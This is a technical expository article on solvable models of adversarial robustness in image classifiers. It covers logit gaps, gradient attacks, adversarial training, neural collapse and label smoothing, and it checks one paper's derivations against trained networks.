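# Solvable models of adversarial robustness and how well their predictions hold in trained networks

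## Logits, logit gaps and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. An image classifier may label a photograph "frog" with near certainty, then label it "truck" after changes to the pixels that a person can hardly see. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering this instability in deep networks in 2014. Defences partly work, but why they work is much less clear. One way to find out is to build a model simple enough to solve on paper and compare its predictions with real networks. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, built such a model around the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier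 converts into probabilities.

### Logits and the logit gap

A classifier for $K$ classes maps an input $x$ to $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, $x$ consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and there are ten logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

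$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on unmodified training inputs.

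The logit gap of an input is its largest logit minus its second largest. If a three-class network produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, the gap is 3 and the softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is. Adding the same constant to all three logits would change none of these figures, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The gap determines the ratio of the two largest probabilities, which here is $e^3$, or about 20. The definition does not use the true label, so a confidently wrong answer also has a large gap.

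### Perturbations and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, chosen so that the classifier errs on $x + \delta$. Researchers usually measure its size with either the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the ordinary length of $\delta$, or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

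Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$$

Every coordinate moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the corresponding step follows the gradient divided by its length. Seguin and colleagues analyse this $\ell_2$ version.

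Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the result back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD about 100,000 times from random points near the same images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss.

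Accuracy under PGD can still overstate a network's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are forms of PGD that set their step size automatically. One increases the cross-entropy, and the other increases a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

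AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) ran it with more steps and restarts, and accuracy fell only marginally for every defence except one, which lost about nine percentage points. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack could lower it.

### Adversarial training and current accuracies

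Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. Seguin and colleagues used standard training on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common image architecture, and got 94.5% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

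Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which a few steps of PGD approximate in practice. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. The best CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reached 46% robust accuracy against the strongest attacks the paper tested.

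The figure is much higher now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with networks that had standard training. The highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 budget, was 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a lower robust accuracy for that network, 73.10%, because an attack that works around one of its unusual components succeeds on more images. The top network on the leaderboard is a different one, published in 2024, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best standard network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50% on clean images, so robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy.

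For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. The best result in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12% robust accuracy, with 78.80% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher result outside that comparison. Its network, adversarially trained on web-scale data, beat the previous AutoAttack record by 11.4 points, which puts its robust accuracy at about 71%.

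### The smallest perturbation that flips a prediction

Robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under any perturbation up to a fixed size. Another way to measure robustness is to find the smallest perturbation that changes an input's predicted class. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness as the average size of this perturbation over all inputs. When the perturbation is small, a short calculation gives an estimate of its size.

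Let $a$ be the class with the largest logit and $b$ the runner-up, and write the gap as $g(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$. The prediction flips from $a$ to $b$ when $g$ reaches zero. If the perturbation is small, the gap changes almost in proportion to it:

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta$$

Among all perturbations of a given length, the one pointing directly against $\nabla g$ lowers the gap most, by $\|\nabla g\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2$. Setting this drop equal to the gap gives the first-order rule:

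$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}$$

So the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction has a length of about the logit gap $g$ divided by the length of its input gradient $\nabla g$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradient $\nabla g$ is the row for class $a$ minus the row for class $b$ in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each input coordinate.

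Suppose the logits are again 4, 1 and 0, the input has two coordinates, and the logits' input gradients are (2, 3), (−1, −1) and (1, 1), respectively. The gap of 3 between the first two logits has gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the rule gives a perturbation of length 3/5 = 0.6. This perturbation is (−0.36, −0.48). It lowers the first logit by 2.16 and raises the second by 0.84, which brings both to 1.84. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, lowering each coordinate by 3/7, or about 0.43, is enough to close the gap.

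The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction may lead to a class other than the runner-up. If the third logit had gradient (−4, −5), its gap to the top logit would still be 4, but the gradient of that gap would be (6, 8), which has length 10. A perturbation of size 0.4 would then change the prediction to the third class. With many classes, one has to compute the ratio of the gap to the length of its gradient for every rival class and take the smallest.

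The rule is exact for a linear classifier and an approximation for anything else. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input changes, which is why the repeated steps of PGD do better than one FGSM step. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the loss gradient at the starting image, and larger perturbations aligned less well with that gradient. At realistic perturbation budgets, the first-order estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

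Doubling every logit raises a network's confidence without making it more robust. The logits in the example become 8, 2 and 0, and the network's confidence in its first choice rises from 93.6% to 99.7%. The gap doubles to 6, but its gradient also doubles, to (6, 8) with length 10, so the smallest flipping perturbation is still 0.6. This perturbation stays exactly the same in any network, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest at any input. A logit gap alone is therefore not enough to determine robustness. Within one network, the logit scale is the same for all inputs, so a larger gap may still indicate a more robust input, provided that the gradients do not grow along with the gaps.

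The logit scale can, however, mislead an evaluator. Multiplying the logits in the example by a hundred makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes too, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. This is a case of gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because the attack's gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences avoids this problem because a common factor cancels.

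Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which the rule applies exactly. Their images are squares of $d$ pixels containing one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. They also add a small constant $a$ to every pixel of the first class and subtract it from every pixel of the second. A linear classifier that sums the pixels gets every image right, because the constant shifts the total. Its score, which corresponds to the gap between two logits, is $\sqrt{d}\,a$ in absolute value. The score's gradient has length one, so the smallest perturbation that flips the label is also $\sqrt{d}\,a$. With four pixels and $a = 0.05$, that is 0.1, or a change of 0.05 to each pixel, while the line stands out from its background by 1. Shrinking $a$ makes this perturbation arbitrarily small while accuracy stays perfect. Conversely, a classifier that gives every image the same label is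 perfectly robust in this sense but cannot tell the classes apart.

### What it means to solve a model, and to test one

The pixel-summing classifier is solvable because a formula in two known quantities, $d$ and $a$, gives its robustness without training or attacking a model. A solvable model can still be complicated, as long as the quantity of interest can be calculated from its assumptions.

No known formula gives a trained deep network's logits from its training data and training procedure, although anyone who has the weights can compute the logits and their gradients for a given image. The network composes many nonlinear functions with millions of weights, which training sets through a long series of small corrections. Seguin and colleagues call direct analytical treatment intractable for this reason. Instead, they keep the trained network's largest logit for each input and replace the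 others with a formula. The resulting solution describes this modified model, and only experiments can show whether it also describes the original network.

A model's prediction can hold in trained networks for the direction of an effect, for the ranking of cases, or for the sizes themselves. Suppose a model predicts that more of some ingredient in training makes a network more robust, and that for three networks trained with increasing amounts of it, the smallest perturbations that flip the classification have sizes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If attacks on the real networks find 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted direction is right, since both larger amounts help, but the ranking is wrong. If they find 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the ranking is right too, but the predicted sizes are twice the measured ones.

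Agreement in direction can be almost no evidence for a model when the set-up guarantees it. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified input is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which rises only when the gap $g$ falls. Every attack that raises the loss must shrink the gap, so a model's prediction that the gap will shrink could not have failed. Rankings are harder to get right by accident, especially over many cases. Agreement in size is the most demanding grade, but it is much weaker evidence if the model has an adjustable constant. Adjusting the constant would account for the factor of two among the three imaginary networks, so testing the predicted sizes would require a fourth network, with the constant fixed beforehand.

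## Finding the logits at a minimum of the loss

To predict how an attack changes a network's logits, a solvable model first needs the logits before the attack. The minimum of the training loss is a natural place to find them, because training moves the network towards it, but cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits. If a ten-class network's logit for the correct class is $G$ above the other nine, which are all equal, the loss is $\log(1 + 9e^{-G})$. This always falls as $G$ grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.24 at a gap of 3.5 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10.

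So anyone building a model has to choose what, if anything, stops the logits from growing. Seguin and colleagues fix the largest logit at its value in a trained network. Researchers studying "neural collapse", a regularity in the last layer of trained networks, instead add a penalty on large weights. Other theorists let the logits grow forever and study the direction in which they grow.

### Fixing the largest logit

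For each training image, Seguin and colleagues hold the largest logit fixed at $\beta$ and look for values of the other logits that minimise the cross-entropy while staying below $\beta$. The resulting surrogate logits have the same training error rate as the network because the top class stays the same.

The exact loss contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the derivation replaces it with a power series around the point where all the other logits are zero, keeping terms up to third order. This requires the other logits to be small. The stated condition is that the length of the vector they form, raised to the fourth power, must be far below $\beta^4$.

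They solve the correct and the misclassified examples separately. For $K$ classes, write $r = (K-1)e^{-\beta}$ and $s = (K-3)e^{-\beta}$. On a correctly classified example, all the wrong classes get the same logit:

$$f_\pm(\beta) = \frac{1+r}{1-r}\left[-1 \pm \sqrt{1 + \frac{2e^{-2\beta}(1-r)}{(1+r)^2}}\,\right]$$

On a misclassified example, $\beta$ belongs to a wrong class. The true class gets the logit $g_\pm$ and the remaining $K-2$ classes get $\psi_\pm$:

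$$g_\pm(\beta) = -\frac{1-s}{1-r}\,[1 \pm \kappa], \qquad \kappa = \frac{1+r}{1-s}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2(1-r)(1-s)}{1+r}}$$

$$\psi_\pm(\beta) = 2\left[\frac{e^{-\beta}}{1-r}\,g_\pm(\beta) - \frac{1+r}{1-s}\right]$$

Each case has two solutions. Seguin and colleagues plot the ones with a positive square root, which are $f_+$ and $g_-$ (the formula for $g$ has a minus sign in front). With ten classes and $\beta = 3.5$, a correctly classified example has one logit of 3.5 and nine of 0.0007. A misclassified example has a logit of 3.5 for the class the network chose, 1.33 for the true class and −3.12 for each of the other eight.

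A solution is valid only if $\beta$ is the largest logit. Almost all solutions for correctly classified examples meet this condition. For misclassified examples, Seguin and colleagues read from a plot that $\beta$ must exceed 3.5. They add that the largest logits of adversarially trained networks average close to 3.5, which they call "a surprising twist".

Every training image has its own $\beta$, which is too many parameters to plot. The paper therefore uses one value, $\beta_\checkmark$, for all correct examples and another, $\beta_\times$, for all misclassified examples, then puts the surrogates back into the exact loss to get a loss surface over two parameters. The loss is close to zero when $\beta_\checkmark$ is large. It is also low when errors have small gaps and correct answers have small to moderate ones, and higher when errors have large gaps and correct answers have small ones.

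Their formulas give an average loss of 0.34 for ten classes, a training error rate of 5%, and both parameters at 3.5. Raising $\beta_\checkmark$ to 8 lowers the loss to 0.12, while raising $\beta_\times$ to 8 instead increases it to 0.59.

### Checking the stationary points

The exact loss has no stationary points with respect to the free logits, although the surrogate logits are supposed to be such points. On a correct example, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is the probability of that class, which is always positive. The loss therefore keeps falling as the wrong logits fall, and approaches zero as they go to minus infinity. Fixing $\beta$ does not prevent this, because the wrong logits can still fall and widen the gap.

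On a misclassified example, the loss also falls as the true class's logit rises. It approaches its lower bound of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) as the true class's logit approaches the top class's and all the other logits go to minus infinity. But $\beta$ must stay strictly the largest, which excludes that limit, so there is no minimum here either.

Cutting off the power series can create stationary points that the exact loss lacks. Let $a = (K-1)/(e^\beta + K - 1)$ be the total probability of the wrong classes when their logits are all zero. If the wrong classes of a correct example share a logit $v$, the loss up to third order is

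$$-\log(1-a) + a v + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a)v^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}a(1-a)(1-2a)v^3$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $a$ gives

$$1 + (1-a)v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)(1-2a)v^2 = 0$$

This equation has real solutions only if $a \ge 1/3$, which means $\beta \le \ln(2(K-1))$. For ten classes, this upper bound is 2.9. For larger $\beta$, even the truncated loss has no stationary point of this kind.

Solutions exist below this value, but the power series is not valid there. At $\beta = 2.5$ the truncated loss has a minimum at $v = -2.06$. The nine wrong logits then have a combined length of 6.2, and its fourth power is 37 times $\beta^4$ when it should be far smaller than $\beta^4$. No choice of $\beta$ avoids this problem, because with ten classes every solution has $|v| \ge 2$, which makes the combined length at least 6, while $\beta$ is below 2.9.

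The printed $f_\pm$ solve a different equation, in which $-1/(e^\beta + K - 1)^2$ replaces the leading 1. At $\beta = 3.5$ this term is −0.0006, so the 1 is effectively missing. That 1 comes from the first-order term of the series, which pushes the wrong logits down. Without it, zero is almost a solution, which explains why $f_+$ is so close to zero. The exact loss still has a slope of 0.21 there.

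The misclassified solution, with logits 3.5, 1.33 and −3.12, fails the same check because the slope of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is not near zero. It is −0.90 for the exact loss and −0.91 for the truncated loss.

The threshold of 3.5 does not follow from the printed formulas either. Solving $\beta = g_-(\beta)$ for ten classes gives 2.78. The denominator under the square root in $\kappa$ may be missing a square, since the one in $f_\pm$ has it, but adding the square only changes the threshold to 2.75. The threshold also depends on the number of classes and would be 4.95 for a hundred. The match with the average logit of robust networks therefore looks like a coincidence, probably involving an error.

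The surrogates for correct examples still have the right shape, with one high logit and all the others equal. For a given sum of the wrong-class logits, the exact loss is lowest when they are equal, because the exponential function is convex and unequal logits make the sum of exponentials larger. This argument does not determine the size of the gap between the high logit and the others. The two-parameter loss surface is also still valid, because it gives the correct loss for the logits plugged into it, whether or not they are stationary. A confident error still has a higher loss than a hesitant one.

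Fixing $\beta$ is therefore justified for describing an already trained network, where one can measure the largest logits and approximate the rest. Fixing $\beta$ does not explain why training produced those logits.

### Adding a penalty

A penalty on large logits gives the loss a real minimum. Suppose a correct example has a gap $G$ to all the other classes, and every unit of gap costs a constant $c$:

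$$\log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-G}\big) + cG$$

The derivative of the first term is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. At the minimum, that probability must therefore equal $c$, and solving for the gap gives

$$G = \ln\frac{(K-1)(1-c)}{c}$$

For ten classes and $c = 0.01$, the gap is 6.8 and the network gives the true class a probability of 99%. The function is convex, so it has no other minimum. When $c$ rises to $(K-1)/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes, the gap shrinks to zero and all classes become equally likely.

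Weight decay gives ordinary training a penalty of roughly this kind. It adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty is quadratic in the weights but can be linear in the gap, because a logit is a product of last-layer weights and features, which are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. If a single weight $w$ and a single feature $h$ must multiply to a logit $z$, and the penalty on them is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_W w^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lambda_H h^2$, then the smallest possible penalty is $\sqrt{\lambda_W \lambda_H}\,|z|$, which is proportional to the size of the logit.

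Theorists make this exact with the unconstrained-features model, which treats the features of every training example as free variables and ignores the layers that compute them. They reason that a large network can produce almost any features. An early paper on the model, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), used a squared-error loss. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) solved the model for cross-entropy with weight decay on both the last-layer weights and the features.

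Their minimum has the pattern that Papyan and colleagues had observed in trained networks in 2020 and named neural collapse:

- All training examples of one class have the same features.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, are equally long and equally far apart, like the corners of a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four.
- The last-layer weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average features.

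With this geometry, every training example has one high logit and $K-1$ equal lower ones. The surrogates for correct examples have the same shape, but here it comes from an actual minimum of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that training can find this minimum if every class has the same number of examples and there are more features than classes. Every point where the gradient is zero is then either a global minimum or a saddle from which the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such saddles.

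To test the prediction, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with three quite different optimisers. All of them reached neural collapse, which appeared even when the labels were random. In another test, they fixed the last layer in the predicted geometry before training and reduced the number of features to the number of classes. ResNet-18 then needed over 20% less memory and was about as accurate. So the predicted pattern carries over to trained networks, at least on training data.

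In most real networks, features cannot be negative. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) proved that the class averages are then at right angles to one another. Zhu and colleagues point out that subtracting the averages' common mean restores the symmetric arrangement.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, worked out the size of the gap as well. They included label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one. With smoothing $\delta$, every class receives a target of $\delta/K$ and the true class another $1-\delta$ on top. For $n$ training examples per class, their solution has the gap

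$$G = \ln\left(\frac{K}{K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H} + \delta} - K + 1\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for $G$ with $c = (K-1)\left(\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H} + \delta/K\right)$, so the contributions of weight decay and label smoothing to $c$ add. With ten classes, a smoothing of 0.1 and no weight decay, $c = 0.09$ and the gap is $\ln 91$, or 4.5. Adding weight decay that contributes 0.01 to $c$ lowers the gap to 4.4. That weight decay alone gives a gap of 6.8, so smoothing has the larger effect in these examples when both are present.

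For weight decay, the predicted size is hard to test, because real training penalises the weights of all layers and has no separate penalty $\lambda_H$ on the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay restrains the features indirectly, since small weights and bounded inputs can only produce bounded features, but this doesn't determine how strong the restraint is.

Seguin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 4,500 images per class. If $\lambda_H$ were also 0.0002, the formula would give a gap of 4.2. If $\lambda_H$ were a hundredth of that value, the gap would be 6.6. Because $\lambda_H$ can be adjusted to fit almost any measured gap, the formula explains why the gap is finite but doesn't really predict its size.

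### Measuring the gap under label smoothing

Label smoothing allows a much better test, because whoever trains the network chooses the amount of smoothing. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced the method to stop the largest logit from growing far above the others. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus $\delta/K$ times the sum of the gaps between the true class and each wrong class. When all those gaps equal $G$, the added term is $cG$ with $c = (K-1)\delta/K$, so the linear penalty is exact. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) instead writes the two-class case as a weighted sum of cross-entropy and a symmetric penalty that grows as the logit moves away from zero.

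*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared the prediction with a network trained on ImageNet. The paper divides the smoothing among the wrong classes only, so $c$ equals the smoothing. With a thousand classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the predicted gap is 9.1. The experiment used two copies of a 50-layer network, one trained with smoothing and one without, and measured the gaps on validation images not used in training. With smoothing, the distribution of gaps was centred on the predicted value.

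The predicted and measured values agree in size with no adjustable constant, but this agreement has two limits. First, the experiment measured the distance from the largest logit to the average of the others. In the model this distance equals the logit gap, but in a real network the second-largest logit is above the average, so the logit gap is smaller. Second, the model predicts the same value for all images, while the measured distances are spread out around it.

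Guo and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on smaller images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on two other datasets for 800 epochs (passes through the training data). Increasing the smoothing shortened both the last-layer weight vectors and the class-average feature vectors, as their formula predicts, which makes the logits smaller.

They also measured how far the networks' confidence on test images differed from their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network without smoothing was too confident, and its confidence matched its accuracy best after they divided all its logits by 1.4. With a smoothing of 0.05, the best divisor was 0.9, so its logits were slightly too small. The gap that minimises the training loss therefore does not necessarily give the most accurate probabilities on test images.

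Smoothing also makes the assumption of equal wrong-class logits more accurate. Guo and colleagues explain that ordinary cross-entropy rewards a high logit for the true class but does little to constrain the differences among the wrong ones. Smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target. In their experiments, networks trained with smoothing came closer to the symmetric pattern than networks trained without it, even when the features of both had collapsed equally far within each class.

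The differences between wrong-class logits that label smoothing removes may be useful. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that student networks perform worse when their teacher was trained with label smoothing. One would expect this if those differences carry information about which classes an image resembles. A model with equal wrong-class logits leaves this information out.

The penalised model also has no training errors. Because its features are free, it places every training example with its own class unless the penalty is strong enough to reduce all gaps to zero. To produce errors, the model would need some limit on what the network can fit.

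Mislabelled images that look just like correctly labelled ones would provide such a limit. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* describes smoothing as keeping the true label most of the time and otherwise drawing a random one. If a tenth of the images of each kind had randomly drawn labels, and the network could not tell which, its average loss would be the smoothed loss with $\delta = 0.1$. With ten classes, the loss would again be lowest at a gap of 4.5, this time without any penalty. The network would predict the usual class for every image of a given kind and be counted wrong on the 9% whose labels had changed. But large networks can memorise even random labels, so this applies only to a network that is too small to memorise them or stops training early.

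### Training without a penalty

If a network can fit the data perfectly and the loss has no penalty, no finite logits minimise the loss. The simplest case is a linear classifier on linearly separable data, where some weights $w$ classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every gap between logits and lowers the loss on every example. The doubling can be repeated indefinitely, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

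Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights, $w/\|w\|$, converges to the maximum-margin solution even though the length of $w$ grows without limit. For two classes, this solution is the boundary with the largest possible distance to the nearest training example, which connects it to robustness. The theorem also has a version for more than two classes.

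This happens because an example with gap $G$ pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly $e^{-G}$, so when all the gaps are large, the examples closest to the boundary have far more influence than the rest. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that for almost all separable datasets, the final direction depends on neither the starting weights nor the step size, as long as the steps stay bounded. When there are more input coordinates than training examples, infinitely many directions fit the data perfectly, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, and the theorem identifies which of them training approaches.

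Convergence is extremely slow. The pull on the gap $G$ is $e^{-G}$, so the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps. Going from a gap of 7 to a gap of 14 takes about 1,100 times as many steps as it took to reach 7. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction converges only logarithmically compared with the loss, so it can keep improving long after the loss is tiny. Any real training run ends at a finite gap, whose size depends on when training stops.

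Part of the result extends to deep networks, even though they are not linear. Lyu and Li proved a similar theorem in 2020 for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that factor. They also measured the margin after dividing out the growth of the weights. According to *Position* (2026), this normalised margin kept rising in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted all the training data. This supports the prediction that the margin rises, but it doesn't show that training gets close to the maximum margin.

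Zhu and colleagues point out that Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, does not in general lead to the maximum margin. But the minimum of the penalised loss is the same for every optimiser that reaches it.

The logits eventually grow so large, and the loss so small, that rounding errors disrupt training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found this in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks, which they fit easily. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed probability of the true class rounds to one once the logit gap reaches about 17, and the gradient for that class's logit then becomes zero.

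In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) corrected this rounding error and found another limit on the logits. They trained with weight decay and Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. After the network had memorised its training data, the logits stopped growing where weight decay balanced the effect of that constant. The logits therefore stayed finite, but their size depended partly on the constant, which appears in none of the formulas for the gap.

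## Calculating how an attack moves the logits

To first order, the effect of a small attack on the logits depends only on the attack's size, the network's probabilities and its Jacobian. Seguin and colleagues use this formula but estimate the Jacobian from their surrogate logits. They conclude that an attack shrinks the logit gap by an amount that grows with the square of the gap, so networks with large gaps should be fragile. But the square appears only because their derivation drops a factor. With that factor restored, the shrinkage is proportional to the gap.

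### The exact linear response

The attack is FGSM with an $\ell_2$ budget:

$$x \;\to\; x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ contains the softmax probabilities and $y$ has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $p - y$ by the transposed Jacobian $J^T$ gives the slope with respect to the pixels, and multiplying the resulting step by $J$ gives the change in the logits:

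$$\delta z \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{J J^T (p - y)}{\|J^T (p - y)\|_2}$$

This is the linear response, so it leaves out terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. The denominator is the normaliser, which gives every attack length $\varepsilon$ no matter how steep the loss is.

With two classes, the attack points directly against the gradient of the gap $g$, so the gap shrinks by $\varepsilon \|\nabla g\|_2$. With more classes, the attack lowers a weighted sum of the gaps between the true class and each wrong class, where each gap is weighted by the wrong class's probability. The gap to the runner-up then shrinks by at most $\varepsilon \|\nabla g\|_2$, and often by nearly that much. In the earlier example with logits 4, 1 and 0, the gap's gradient has length 5, and the attack lowers the gap by 4.998 per unit of budget.

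The surrogates for correctly classified images have equal logits for all wrong classes, so the weights are equal too. The attack therefore points opposite to the gradient of $D$, the true class's logit minus the average of the others. To first order, it reduces $D$ by $\varepsilon \|\nabla D\|_2$.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how well first-order formulas of this kind hold in trained networks. They used the formula for the loss, which predicts that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the loss gradient (for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, again the sum of absolute values).

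They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalties, and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. A network's average gradient length almost completely determined how often the attack succeeded, whichever training method was used. First-order effects therefore seem to account for most of the vulnerability at this budget, which is about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

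### Replacing the network by a linear map

The linear response is only useful on paper if there is also a formula for $J$. Seguin and colleagues get one by replacing the whole network with a linear map from pixels to surrogate logits. Let $X$ be a matrix with one training image per row, each scaled to length one, and let $Z$ contain the corresponding surrogate logits. They look for weights $B$ that bring $XB$ as close as possible to $Z$ while the overall size of the weights stays fixed. The solution is

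$$B = (X^T X - \lambda I)^{-1} X^T Z$$

where the number $\lambda$ enforces the fixed size. When $\lambda$ is negative, this is ridge regression, which means least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The derivation also adds random noise to $Z$ and then lets the noise go to zero.

The formula comes from *A spin glass model for reconstructing nonlinearly encrypted signals corrupted by noise* (Fyodorov, 2018). In the linear case, the problem is to recover an unknown signal of known Euclidean length from noisy random combinations of its entries, with at least as many combinations as entries. The formula is ordinary algebra and holds for any matrix $X$, but Fyodorov's results on the typical behaviour of the solution assume Gaussian random coefficients, and photographs don't fit that assumption. The condition that fixes $\lambda$ can also have several solutions, only one of which gives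 the minimum.

A linear map has the same Jacobian, $B^T$, at every image. Writing $z_\nu$ for the surrogate logits of training image $\nu$, the matrix in the linear response becomes

$$J J^T = B^T B = \sum_{\nu} \sum_{\rho} \Omega_{\nu\rho} \, z_\nu z_\rho^T, \qquad \Omega = X (X^T X - \lambda I)^{-2} X^T$$

The model keeps only the terms with $\nu = \rho$, so each training image contributes through its own logits alone. With $\Omega_\nu$ for these diagonal entries and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the change in the logits of an attacked image with label $y$ is, in the paper's equation 8,

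$$\delta z = \varepsilon \sum_\nu \Omega_\nu \, [z_\nu \cdot (\mathbf{1} - K y)] \, z_\nu$$

The bracket equals $-(K-1) D_\nu$, where $D_\nu$ is computed from the logits of training image $\nu$: the logit for the attacked image's class minus the average of the others. The attacked image's own $D$ therefore shrinks by $\varepsilon (K-1) \sum_\nu \Omega_\nu D_\nu^2$. Averaging this over the $K$ classes that the attacked image could belong to gives equation 9:

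$$\text{shrinkage} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} \sum_\nu \Omega_\nu \sum_{i<j} (z_{\nu,i} - z_{\nu,j})^2$$

The inner sum runs over all pairs of classes. For a correctly classified training image with gap $G$, the sum equals $(K-1)G^2$, so the image adds $\varepsilon \Omega_\nu G^2$ to the shrinkage. Misclassified training images add terms of a different form.

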